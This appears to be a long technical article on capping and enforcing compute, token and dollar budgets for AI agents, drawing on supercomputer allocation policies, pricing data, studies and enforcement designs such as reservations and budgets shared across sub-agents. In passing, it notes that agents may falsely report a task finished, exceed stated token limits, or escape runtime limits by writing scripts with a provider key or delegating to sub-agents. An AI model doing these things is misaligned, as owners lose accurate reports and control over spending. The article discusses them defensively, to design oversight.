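NERSC treats exhausted compute and storage allocations differently. If a project has used up its computing time, its members can still submit jobs to a class called "overrun". These jobs aren't charged, but they have very low priority, and more important work can interrupt them after two hours. If a project has used up its space in the long-term file archive, its members can read and delete files but can't add any. Unused processor time can't be saved for later, so letting a project without a balance use it takes little from others. A full archive, however, has no spare space until someone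 deletes something.

Other centres run similar low-priority queues, called backfill because they fill gaps in the schedule. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility near Chicago lets projects with a negative balance continue in backfill. Argonne's Laboratory Computing Resource Center also moves users who have exhausted a quarter's time to backfill, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations*, but limits backfill jobs to 12 hours on two of its machines.

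This is a sensible way to share a machine, but as a check on an agent it has the same weakness as a spending cap that resets automatically each month. The queue may slow the agent down when demand is high and hardly affect it when demand is low. A quota meant to prompt a review has to be a hard limit, even if that leaves processors idle.

### Taking back unused supercomputer hours

Research centres often grant time as a yearly total, so they face the late-claims problem in its original form. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that on 1 April 2024, 27.0% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial GPU grant by the end of the year, while 7.3% had already used that much. By 1 October the figures were 39.7% and 23.9%. Some projects had time they were unlikely to use, while others had almost run out. NERSC's *Allocation Year Transition* confirms that balances from 2023 did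 not carry over into 2024.

NERSC currently takes back part of the unused time during the first three quarters of the year and returns it to the government research programme that granted it, whose managers can give it to other projects. A project that loses time may ask for more later. NERSC exempts several special categories, as well as new projects for their first 60 days, and changes the schedule and amounts each year. It says the policy is meant to keep the machine productive all year and shorten the queues towards the end.

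Allocation reductions cancel claims on future hours so that someone else can use them, but they can't recover hours that have already passed. Under the 2024 formula in NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, a project lost hours equal to half of any shortfall against its planned use. A project with 1,000 hours that planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50 lost 100. NERSC compared use with the plan again in July and October.

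Suppose the operator of the ten-team cluster applied this formula a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the month. Each team that had used nothing would lose 900, then 1,800, then 2,700 hours, leaving it with 1,800. The five late teams would then claim 9,000 hours in the last three days instead of 36,000. That is still more than the 7,200 available, but a queue could handle much of the difference. The operator could also have offered the other teams more hours earlier in the month, before those hours passed unused.

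A centre can measure the shortfall against a steady pace or against the project's own plan. *Resource Allocation Reductions*, the rules of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, illustrates the difference with two projects that each have 100,000 units for the year. One plans to use 25,000 a quarter. The other plans to use 10,000 in the first quarter, for development, and 30,000 in each of the rest. Both use 9,000 in the first quarter. The first project has used 36% of what it planned for the quarter and loses 13,750 units under NLR's table, while the second has used 90% and loses nothing.

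Planned use is fairer to projects that have to write their programs before running them, but the five late teams could have declared from the start that they would run everything in the last three days. They would then all have been on plan when they arrived at once. NERSC guards against this by checking the plans together. If the plans put too much of the year's work into one quarter, NERSC raises this with users and programme managers early in the year.

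Reductions may also encourage waste, and the formula affects how much. NLR removes nothing from a project that has used more than 70% of its plan, but removes 20% of the planned amount from one slightly below that. A project that has used 17,400 units of a 25,000-unit plan would lose 5,000, but it could avoid the loss by using another 200 on pointless computing. An agent makes such waste easier because it can run pointless jobs without taking up anyone's time.

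NERSC's 2024 formula had no such step. At any one reduction, a project that had used an extra hour lost only half an hour less. But the same hour counted again at later reductions, so a project that expected to stay behind all year might still have gained hours overall by wasting some.

ALCF's *Pullback Policy* also sets stepped reductions, but these are maximums, and ALCF decides each case in discussion with the lead researcher. On 1 September, for example, a project in ALCF's largest programme that has used less than a third of its allocated time can lose up to half of what remains. Discussing each case takes staff time, but it makes projects less likely to benefit from wasteful computing, since someone may ask what the computing was for.

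The practice of reclaiming unused time is at least two decades old. In May 2005, Verdier told NERSC's users in *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7* that projects that had used less than 25% of their allocation would lose a quarter of the unused balance, and those below 10% would lose half. The practice is still spreading to new grants. From 1 November 2026, the US Department of Energy's ALCC programme will take 25% of the unused balance from projects that have used less than 10% of their time, and 15% from those between 10% and 25%, according to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*.

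### Prepaid tokens, expiring credits and subscriptions

Prepaid tokens are a stock for the buyer, but the seller supplies them from a pool of computing capacity. The buyer's balance remains until someone uses it, and it can run out early. Suhy reports in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* that the US Army had used up its yearly supply by mid-June 2026. The seller's machines can process a certain number of tokens a minute, and any capacity they don't use is lost.

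A rate limit can prevent a buyer from using all of a prepaid balance before it expires. Suppose a buyer holds 10 billion prepaid input tokens, and the provider accepts at most 2 million a minute from that buyer. As with the cluster, the minimum time needed to use the balance is *B*/*r*, the balance divided by the rate, which here is 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. If the tokens expire in two days, the buyer can use no more than 5.76 billion of them, and the other 4.24 billion will expire unused. A buyer should do this calculation before purchasing, because the account page will include the unusable tokens in the balance until they expire.

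The seller promises the same capacity more than once. If its machines can process 20 million tokens a minute, ten such buyers can run at their limits together. With fifty buyers, the seller relies on most of them staying well below their limits at any given moment. A prepaid balance therefore doesn't guarantee that the seller can serve an agent at busy times, such as nine on a Monday morning. An owner who needs that assurance has to buy guaranteed capacity.

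Rate limits are also a crude way for the seller to protect its machines. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, points out that they ignore differences in the computing resources each request needs. Cunningham's alternative, called token pools, entitles each customer to a number of tokens per second, a number of simultaneous requests, and an amount of the memory that holds a model's earlier computation. The system uses the same figures to decide which requests to accept and how many machines to run, so that entitlements don't exceed capacity. Low-priority requests use any capacity the others leave idle. This is close to Borg's approach, with units suited to language models.

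Expiry makes a prepaid balance behave more like a pool. It protects the seller from having to serve several years of saved tokens at once, but it can also cause a rush before the deadline as owners try to use up their tokens, much as government departments rush to spend their budgets at the end of a financial year. Shorter terms make the rush smaller. If the ten-team cluster issued its shares weekly, each team would get 1,680 hours, and five teams that saved theirs for the last three days of the week would ask for 8,400. The cluster can supply 7,200 in that time, leaving a shortfall of 1,200 hours, compared with 28,800 under monthly shares. Shorter terms are worse for teams whose work comes in bursts, because they can no longer save a quiet week's hours for a busy one.

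A fixed-price subscription gives the buyer access to the pool but no stock. According to BCG, providers with flat pricing used to manage busy periods by imposing rate limits, making users wait or slowing the service. Customers paid the same price for worse service. In 2026 several companies moved away from this approach. The coding service Windsurf replaced its flat credits with hard weekly limits in March, and Anthropic began charging business customers $20 a seat plus a price per token in April.

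A weekly limit works like a rate limit with a very long period. It protects the subscriber from an unlimited bill, but an agent left running on the first night of the week can use up the whole allowance before anyone starts work. The subscriber must then wait several days, even if the provider's machines are idle.

A dollar budget is a stock whatever the agent buys with it, because unspent money keeps and the owner can move it between teams. How much computing it buys depends on the state of the pool. According to BCG, an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, cost about $8 at its peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. A team that budgeted $100 for 51 hours at the late 2025 price would have got only 38 hours in April. BCG also expects token prices to start varying with demand, rising at busy times and falling overnight. If they do, an agent with no deadline can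 save money by waiting, while one that has to finish on Monday morning will need a larger budget for the same work.

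## Choosing what to measure and how much to grant

Money is the best main unit for most budgets, because an owner can add up tokens, searches and machine time only once each has a price. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of a run as *C* = *C*<sub>tokens</sub> + Σ *n<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>*, where *C*<sub>tokens</sub> is the price of the tokens, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of calls to tool *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the price of one call.

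Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a hard dollar limit for agents that the company hosts. The limit counts tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at $0.08 an hour. An agent that uses $2 of tokens, makes 150 searches and runs for five hours has used $3.90 of its budget.

A dollar limit does little to stop an agent from overloading a free public website. If a script fetches the pages without sending them to the model, the only added charge is for running time, at 8 cents an hour. Dollar figures can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that its software kit for building agents estimates costs from a built-in price list, so the estimates can differ from the actual bill when prices change or the software doesn't recognise a model.

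The other common units have different gaps:

| Unit | What a limit on it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The total for everything with a price | Free services, machines the owner already has |
| Tokens | Growing records, long reasoning | Paid tools, local computing, price differences between models |
| Processor-hours | Heavy local work, such as test suites | The remote model, memory held while the agent waits |
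| Elapsed time | Stalled runs, loops left on overnight | Many copies running at once |
| Tool calls | Retry loops, endless searching | The price and size of each call |
| Agents running at once | Fan-out, sudden load on a shared pool | How long each agent runs |

### Why one unit is not enough

A token limit doesn't stop an agent from spending money on paid tools. In *Budgets*, a worked example from Anthropic, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent ten cents to write a market survey. The agent made ten web searches and stopped at 12 cents, with only 471 input and 606 output tokens recorded. Avilla describes the limit as counting only tokens, but at the price in Anthropic's documentation, the searches alone would cost ten cents. Unless the record leaves out a lot of cached input, searches probably made up most of the bill. They would barely have counted toward a limit of 100,000 tokens.

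Token prices also vary widely between models. Aran Khanna of Archera.ai, a firm that helps companies cut their cloud costs, told the newspaper Mint that Anthropic's Sonnet model can in some cases cost a twentieth as much as its Opus model, and that Kimi, an open model from China, can cost a twentieth as much as Sonnet. An agent that switches from Kimi to Opus could therefore spend 400 times as much on the same number of tokens.

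Token counts also depend on the counting method. The agent from the section on overruns starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 a turn. If text counts against its million-token budget every time the agent resends it, the budget runs out after 23 turns. If each piece of text counts only once, the budget lasts for 491 turns. An owner who copies a token limit from one system to another should check which method each one uses.

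Elapsed time is easy to measure accurately, but an agent with an hour to work can start twenty copies of itself and do twenty hours of work. Limiting the number of agents running at once prevents this. If at most *N* agents run at once, each spends no more than *r* dollars an hour, and all of them must stop after *T* hours, the total cannot exceed *NrT*. For example, four agents at $6 an hour for two hours can spend at most $48. If any one of the three limits is missing, the total has no ceiling.

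Liu and colleagues set their budgets in tool calls. They reasoned that calls determine how much outside information an agent can obtain, and that nobody can set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps. But the number of calls is a poor measure of cost. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents spend, charges 18 units for a keyword search, 260 for a call to a deep research tool and 520 for paging a human expert, so ten calls can cost anywhere from 180 to 5,200 units.

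An owner can start with a dollar limit, then add limits on elapsed time, on the number of agents running at once, and on any free action that burdens someone else. Ye and Tan reduce such a list to one number, the fraction used of the limit closest to running out.

Every limit also needs a scope. Anthropic's dollar limit applies to each session separately, including automatically scheduled sessions. A $20 limit on a job that starts every hour therefore allows $480 a day.

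### Sizing a limit from past runs

Average token use is a poor basis for setting a run's limit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use in agentic coding is heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs use far more than the rest. A limit near the average would stop many ordinary runs, and one high enough to allow every recorded run might stop almost nothing.

Asking the agent for an estimate helps only a little. In the same study, agents' predictions of their own token use correlated weakly to moderately with their actual use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports more success with a lightweight probe that predicts the cost of a new coding task. It also found that describing the task more carefully can greatly reduce token use in some cases, so an owner should improve the instructions before measuring anything.

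The next step is to log a few hundred runs of the same type of task. A company with no history can follow Anthropic's advice to establish a baseline with a small pilot group. These runs also need a safety limit, set several times higher than any cost the owner expects. The log should record every unit in the table above and whether the run succeeded. Someone other than the agent has to judge success, because an agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't.

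The owner then looks at the costs of the successful runs alone. The 95th percentile is the cost that 95% of these runs stay within, and the 99th is the cost that 99% stay within. Percentiles of all runs would include the runaway failures that the limit is supposed to stop, which can push the limit far too high.

Finally, the owner compares the benefit of a higher limit with its cost. If a finished task is worth *V*, raising the limit is worthwhile when *V* times the number of extra successes exceeds the extra spending, including the additional money spent on runs that still fail at the higher limit.

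### A worked example

In this invented example, an owner logs 1,000 runs of one task under a safety ceiling of $100 per run. Twenty failed runs reach the ceiling, and two successful runs finish just below it.

| Cost of the run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 500 | 20 |
| $3 | 300 | 30 |
| $8 | 80 | 20 |
| $20 | 18 | 10 |
| $100 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The 95th percentile of cost among successful runs is $8 and the 99th is $20, so the owner considers slightly higher limits of $10 and $25. The 99th percentile across all 1,000 runs is $100, so a limit based on all runs would stay at the safety ceiling.

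To find the total cost under each limit, the owner counts runs below the limit at their full cost and all others at the limit. This assumes that an unfinished run is worth nothing and that the new limit doesn't change how the agent works.

| Limit | Successes kept | Runs stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 880 | 50 | $2,810 |
| $25 | 898 | 22 | $3,420 |
| $100 | 900 | 20 | $5,070 |

Raising the limit from $10 to $25 allows 18 more successes and costs another $610, or about $34 per success. If a finished task is worth $50, the owner should choose the $25 limit, and if it is worth $20, the owner should choose the $10 limit. Raising the limit from $25 to $100 allows only two more successes, at $825 each.

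Which limit is better depends heavily on the rarest runs. If 60 failures had reached the ceiling instead of 20, raising the limit from $10 to $25 would have cost $1,210, or $67 per extra success, and the lower limit would be better for a task worth $50. Small logs are unreliable for the same reason. In a log of 50 successes, there is about a 60% chance that none exceeds the true 99th percentile, in which case the owner can't tell from the log how expensive a rare but legitimate run can be.

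A lower limit becomes more attractive if a stopped run can continue later, because the owner then loses some time and the cost of a review instead of the whole value of the task. Anthropic's hosted sessions pause at the limit and keep their files and history, and Avilla's survey agent finished its work for $1.83 after the limit went up. Under the $10 limit, someone would review 50 runs, of which 20 would go on to succeed.

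Once a limit takes effect, the log no longer shows how much the stopped runs would have needed. An owner can keep the figures current by letting a small random share of runs continue to the old safety ceiling. The owner should also measure again after changing the model or the tools.

### Whether to tell the agent its budget

The calculation above assumes the agent doesn't know its limit. An agent that knows its budget could plan around it, for example by reserving enough to write up its results. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested how well models do this.

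Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, tested single questions, not agents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used 258 output tokens on an arithmetic problem when told to think step by step. It used 86 when also told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. All three answers were correct, but the model exceeded both limits, and the tighter one produced the longer answer. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and suggest that the model stops following a limit it cannot meet and returns to its usual length.

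The TALE method avoids setting impossible limits by first asking the model to estimate how many tokens a question needs, then including that number in the prompt. It cut token use by 67% on average and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Stating a budget can therefore save a lot of money, but the model may still exceed it.

Liu and colleagues studied agents that search the web. Their main test used Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. They limited the agent's calls to each of two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages. In some runs, a component called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained after every tool result.

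| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees its budget | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

A larger budget alone did little. Raising the limit from 30 calls to 100 added less than half a search per question, because the agent usually stopped when it thought it had found an answer or was stuck. With the tracker and only 10 calls per tool, the agent did as well as it did with 100 calls and no tracker, and it cost 31% less.

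The tracker also gave the agent brief advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels, so the counter may not account for all of the gains. The gains were also small. With 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, and each figure varied by 1.2 points across repeated runs. But accuracy improved in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

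Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which considers how much budget remains when deciding whether to pursue a lead, try another or start again. It scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with the same 100-call limits, partly because it used more of the budget by making new attempts after it had an answer that passed its own check. A version that stopped at the first such answer scored 18.7%. An owner who wants to save money would need the version that stops early.

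Wu and colleagues tested whether agents that know their budget and the price of each tool spend more only when it is worthwhile. In 115 tasks, the agent could find the answer only with the deep research tool, and the whole path to it cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the tool when its budget was 202 units, which was too little for that path. It used the tool in one task with 370 units and in three with 644.

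Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake in 72 other tasks, where a cheap search was enough. As its budget rose from 90 units to 240 and then 480, its average spending rose from 116 to 191 and then 248. The first average exceeds the budget because the test recorded overspending as a failure instead of blocking it. At the largest budget, the model bought deep research it didn't need in 19.4% of tasks, up from 1.4%. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per budget, with invented prices, and newer models may do better. But their results show that some agents spend more when given a larger budget, even if the task doesn't require it, while others barely respond to it.

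The results also show why an owner should measure the resources used per success. In the main test, GPT-5.4 used an average of 97 units per task, while Anthropic's Sonnet used 207. But GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 3.9% of tasks, against 24% for Sonnet, so it used about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

To use a budget well, an agent must also know how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks that included a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed the record of each run up to every step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

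All five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, on all four types of task. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

The warnings still had some value. If an operator had stopped each run at its first "impossible", the failed runs would have used 28% to 64% fewer tokens, depending on the model, and the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every step, and they were close to zero in web research, where most runs were too short for a warning to help. In the warehouse task, a simple projection from the average cost per step often predicted the final cost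 as well as the models did, so an operator may not need to ask the agent.

Model providers have begun to build visible budgets into their products. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a trial feature that shows Claude a running count of the tokens it has left for a task. The count covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers, but not old text that the customer's program resends. In Anthropic's three-turn example, the program sends about 20,800 tokens of input and the model writes 15,000, but the countdown falls by only 19,000, so it can't replace tracking the bill.

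Claude's visible token budget is also advisory. Claude may exceed it if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing, and a separate setting caps the length of each response. Anthropic recommends first measuring token use without a visible budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile of that use. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. GPT-4o-mini instead ignored an impossible limit, but in either case the owner doesn't get a complete job within the budget. Anthropic gives no figures on how closely Claude keeps to its budget.

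On this evidence, telling an agent its budget is worth trying, as long as separate software enforces the real limit. The agent should see a figure slightly below that limit, as White's shopping agent in the 1990s kept back a tenth of its allowance to get home and report. Before adopting this, the owner should run the same tasks with and without the visible budget and compare the cost per success. This would show whether the agent gives up early or spends more because the budget allows it.

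### Caps per person

Many companies set limits per employee rather than per run. According to Mint, Uber said in April 2026 that it had used up its annual AI budget in four months. It then limited every employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. Bloomberg's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026) reports that the limits apply only to agentic coding software, such as Cursor and Claude Code. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap.

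Because each tool has its own cap, an employee who reaches the limit on one can move to another. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay for Uber's software engineers in the United States. He considered the policy a sensible response to overspending.

Ramp, which provides corporate credit cards, found that the 1% of its clients with the highest AI spending per employee spent about $7,450 per employee each month, while the median client spent $11. A uniform cap therefore mainly affects a few heavy users. Rachel Laycock of the consultancy Thoughtworks told Mint that companies often give the most tokens to employees in their core business, such as engineers at a technology firm, because they expect the most value there.

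A cap per person made more sense when one person used one tool at a time. An agent that spends $30 an hour takes 50 hours to reach a $1,500 cap, but 25 such agents working for the same person take two hours. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but the person running 25 agents has much less time to notice a problem. The agents also share the cap, so if one faulty agent spends $1,000 overnight, the other 24 have $500 between them for the rest of the month.

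A cap on each employee's account can miss spending by agents that don't belong to any one person. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* covers a service that lets colleagues give Claude work in shared Slack channels. The charges go to the organisation's balance, not to individual accounts, so the organisation has to set a separate monthly limit. Scheduled jobs can cause the same problem, and so can agents created by other agents, unless the software charges their use to the person who started the first agent.

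A company can keep the monthly cap and add limits on the cost of each run and on the number of runs at once. If each run is limited to $25 and each employee to ten runs at a time, an employee's agents can put at most $250 at risk at any moment, and one faulty run can use at most a sixtieth of a $1,500 monthly cap. A faulty scheduler that kept restarting a failing task could still use the whole $1,500 in sixty runs, and only the monthly cap would stop it.

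## Enforcing the limit and dividing it among sub-agents

A limit works only if something checks it before the agent spends the money. Many products check afterwards, sometimes hours later, and an agent can spend a lot in that time.

Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes a monthly budget for agents on the company's data platform. The owner sets the limit in credits, Snowflake's billing unit, and attaches an automatic action to each threshold, such as a warning at 80% and the loss of access at 100%. Snowflake adds up usage only periodically, so access may end up to eight hours after spending passes the limit, or up to two hours with a faster option.

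An agent that uses $30 of credits an hour can spend another $240 during an eight-hour delay. The owner can allow for this by ending access when spending reaches *B* − *rd*, where *B* is the budget, *r* is the highest combined rate at which the agents can spend, and *d* is the delay. With a $1,000 budget and one agent, that threshold is $760. But 25 such agents can spend $6,000 during the delay, so no threshold can keep them within $1,000.

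Ending access doesn't always stop the spending either, because it removes a role from the user, who may still be able to reach the agent through another role. Snowflake also counts usage toward the product where a request starts, so requests that reach the agent through CoWork, another Snowflake product, don't count toward a budget that covers only the agent.

### Checking after each call

Docker's agent software checks much more often, at the end of every turn, but a run can still exceed its limit by up to the cost of the turn in progress. Docker's sample stop message shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.0300. That overrun is harmless, but if the last turn had cost 50 cents, the run would have cost more than 50 cents despite its three-cent limit.

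Khan ran the same task, which provokes repeated retries, under several kinds of control with a budget of 0.54 cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests on to model providers. The table gives average spending as a share of the budget, over ten runs for each entry:

| Control | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
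| LangGraph, at most 20 steps | 118% | 881% |
| CrewAI, at most 5 rounds | 80% | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, at most 4 turns | 32% | 908% |
| LangGraph with a cost check after each call | 116% | 168% |
| LiteLLM with a cost check after each call | 105% | 168% |
| Khan's software, which checks before each call | 12% | 0% |

With the same five-round limit, spending stayed below the budget for one model and reached fourteen times the budget for the other. The cost checks worked much better, but they let through the call that took spending over the budget. Khan's software kept spending within the budget every time, but with Claude it did so by refusing every call, so the agent did no work.

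Another test used a larger Claude model and a budget of two cents. The other five controls exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. Khan set the models to give nearly the same answers each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one observation than to 30.

### Reserving the money first

A check before the call has to deal with the fact that nobody knows the price yet. Ye and Tan point out that a program learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends, so their own monitor can stop the next call but not an expensive one already running. Reservation, the method in Chen and colleagues' gateway, gets around this by holding the most a call could cost until the real cost is known:

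1. The program estimates the most the call can cost. At illustrative prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 80,000 tokens of input and an output limit of 20,000 can cost at most 40 cents.
2. It holds that amount if the budget can cover it on top of everything already spent or held. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. It runs the call.
4. It settles the reservation to the real cost. If the model writes only 5,000 tokens, the call costs 25 cents and the other 15 go back into the budget.
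5. If the program can't find out what happened to the call, it charges the full 40 cents.

The program admits a call with a maximum cost of *q* only when *q* ≤ *B* − *S* − *H*, where *B* is the budget, *S* is the amount spent and *H* is the total of all current holds. It must check the balance and place the hold in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could check the balance for a second call before placing the first call's hold, and admit both calls against the same money.

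Suppose an agent with a $5 budget has spent $4.20 and wants to make three of these calls at the same moment. If each call checks the balance separately, each finds 80 cents free. All three go ahead, and spending can reach $5.40. Reservation admits only two:

| Event | Spent | Held | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the calls | $4.20 | $0.00 | $0.80 |
| Call A reserves 40 cents | $4.20 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
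| Call B reserves 40 cents | $4.20 | $0.80 | $0.00 |
| The program refuses call C | $4.20 | $0.80 | $0.00 |
| Call A settles at 25 cents | $4.45 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| Call B's connection drops, and the program charges the maximum | $4.85 | $0.00 | $0.15 |

A program can sometimes shrink a call instead of refusing it. If A and B had both settled at 22 cents, 36 cents would have been available, and C could have run with its output limit cut from 20,000 tokens to 16,000. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent-building library that similarly caps each answer at the number of tokens left in the budget. A shortened answer may break off before it is useful.

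Settlement also depends on the provider reporting the real cost. Khan simulated a provider that underreported use, running each case 1,000 times with a two-cent budget. When the provider reported half the real use, 666 runs went over budget, and the average overrun was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every run went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to about 23%.

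A program that never returns the unused part of a reservation doesn't need the provider's figure. In the example, it would charge 40 cents for a 25-cent call and run out of budget much sooner.

### When nobody knows whether a call went through

Charging the maximum for a lost call keeps the same money from being spent twice, though the call may never have reached the provider. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) shows how double spending can happen if the program returns the money too soon. One agent makes a payment and gets no reply. The program assumes that the payment failed and puts the money back, and a second agent spends it. Then the original payment completes too.

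The paper's solution is to hold the reservation until there is proof either way. Each reservation has an identifying key, so a duplicate receipt can't settle it twice. If there is verified proof that nothing happened, the money goes back to the budget. If nobody can ever find out, the budget permanently loses the reserved amount.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same caution to crashes. Agent libOS is a runtime, the program that runs agents and carries out their actions, and it treats each agent much as an operating system treats a process. Before it contacts an outside service, it saves a record of the intended action and the reservation. If there is no record after a crash, the runtime never sent the request. If there is a record but the runtime can show that it had not yet contacted the service, it releases the reservation. In all other cases, it treats the outcome as unknown and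 charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement.

It also doesn't repeat the request automatically, because the service may have acted even if no reply arrived. For some services, it can check for a receipt instead. Avoiding a repeated action matters more than avoiding a repeated charge. Paying twice for a 40-cent answer is a small loss, but an agent that repeats a flight booking after a time-out may buy two tickets.

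### Where to put the limit

Whoever chooses a method must also choose which program applies it. That choice determines what can be counted toward the limit and how easily an agent or a careless programmer can get around the limit.

| Place | What it can count | What it misses | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All use of an account with that provider | Other providers, local work, which sub-agent made the call | Someone with another account |
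| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, even to several providers | Local work, requests sent by another route | Anyone who has a provider's key |
| Agent runtime | Agents, sub-agents, their model calls and tools | Programs that run outside it | An agent that can start such a program, or anyone who can edit the settings |
| Program code | Each operation and its purpose | Other copies of the same program | A programmer who forgets the check, or an agent that can edit the code |

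Khan considers the provider's limits the strongest within their scope, because no code on the customer's side can bypass them. But a provider usually can't tell which sub-agent made a request, and it can't see what the customer spends with other providers. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's limit as a backstop and setting a separate limit for each agent within it. A company might cap its account at $200 a day and each run at $5. If the per-run limit fails, the company loses at most about $200 that day.

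The agent should not hold the provider's key. A coding agent that has the key and can run commands can write a short script that calls the model directly, and a limit in the runtime would not count those calls. The agent could do this without bad intent, since a script that sends a thousand documents to a model may be a sensible way to do the job. In Zhang's system, the owner sets the keys and addresses of outside services in advance, and the model can only choose among those services. Zhang warns that a separately authorised program still runs with all the rights of the user's account on the machine, so an owner also needs to isolate the machine or restrict the account.

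Limits in program code have a narrower weakness. Khan's budget applies only within a single running program. If a company runs three copies to handle more traffic and gives each a $5 budget, together they can spend $15. The copies need a shared counter that can handle lost replies and crashes.

Dollar limits can also fail when the runtime has no price for the model. Docker counts such a model as free, though it displays a warning, so an agent using an expensive model through a private address could run indefinitely. Adding a token limit or entering the price by hand would prevent this.

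### Charging the whole chain of parents

Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. If each sub-agent's use counts only against its own budget, an agent can avoid its limit by delegating. Telescript prevented this in the 1990s by making an agent share its allowance with any agents it created.

Zhang's runtime charges every use to the agent responsible and to each of its ancestors. Suppose a main agent has a $5 limit, its sub-agent has a $2 limit, and a helper under the sub-agent has a $1 limit. If the helper makes a 40-cent call, all three have 40 cents less to spend. The call must fit within all three limits, so the runtime refuses it if the main agent has only 30 cents left, even if the helper has spent nothing.

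This example uses dollars for simplicity, but Zhang's runtime counts resources, not money. It keeps separate totals for model calls, tokens, tool calls, bytes read and written, processor time and several other resources. It counts a model call and its automatic retries as one call, so an owner who allows 50 calls may find more than 50 requests in the provider's records. Zhang's main results cover completed tasks and unauthorised actions, so they don't show how well the accounting works when many agents use resources at once.

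### Separate allotments

The parent can instead give each sub-agent an allotment and deduct it from its own budget. The conservation rule says that the parent's own use plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents may not exceed the parent's budget. If the parent has a budget *B*, uses *c* itself and gives sub-agent *j* an allotment *b<sub>j</sub>*, then

*c* + Σ *b<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *B*.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies this rule to six resources at once and proves that it limits the total, however many levels of sub-agents there are. The proof starts with agents that have no sub-agents, which stay within their own budgets. A parent's total is its own use plus the totals of its sub-agents. This can't exceed *c* + Σ *b<sub>j</sub>*, which the rule keeps within *B*. The same step works for each level above.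 The proof requires that every agent stops at its own limit and that retries draw on the same budget.

If the main agent already knows which sub-agents it will need, a program can check the whole plan before making any model call. The paper contrasts this with Ye and Tan's system, which it says enforces the rule only after agents have used resources. The difference may be smaller than the paper suggests, because Ye and Tan describe a check when the main agent hands out the allotments. An agent that decides on its sub-agents as it goes needs a check at that point anyway.

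A main agent needs to keep part of its budget, because if it hands out everything, it can't pay to read its sub-agents' answers. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. The main agent can divide the rest equally or in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or the sub-agents can request amounts, up to a cap. With a $10 budget, 10% held back and difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, three sub-agents get $4.50, $3.00 and $1.50. If the first finishes for $2.50, its unspent $2 joins the $1 held back, which makes $3 in the common pot. A program should return unspent money only after all of the sub-agent's calls have settled, or it may spend the same money twice.

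Small arithmetic mistakes can let agents exceed their limits. *Concordat*'s software correctly subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the parent's budget, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $5 could give a sub-agent minus $5 and end up with $10. That version's ready-made programs for running agents also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The next version fixed both faults. *Concordat* also doesn't allow a sub-agent unlimited use of any resource that its parent has a limit on.

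### One shared wallet

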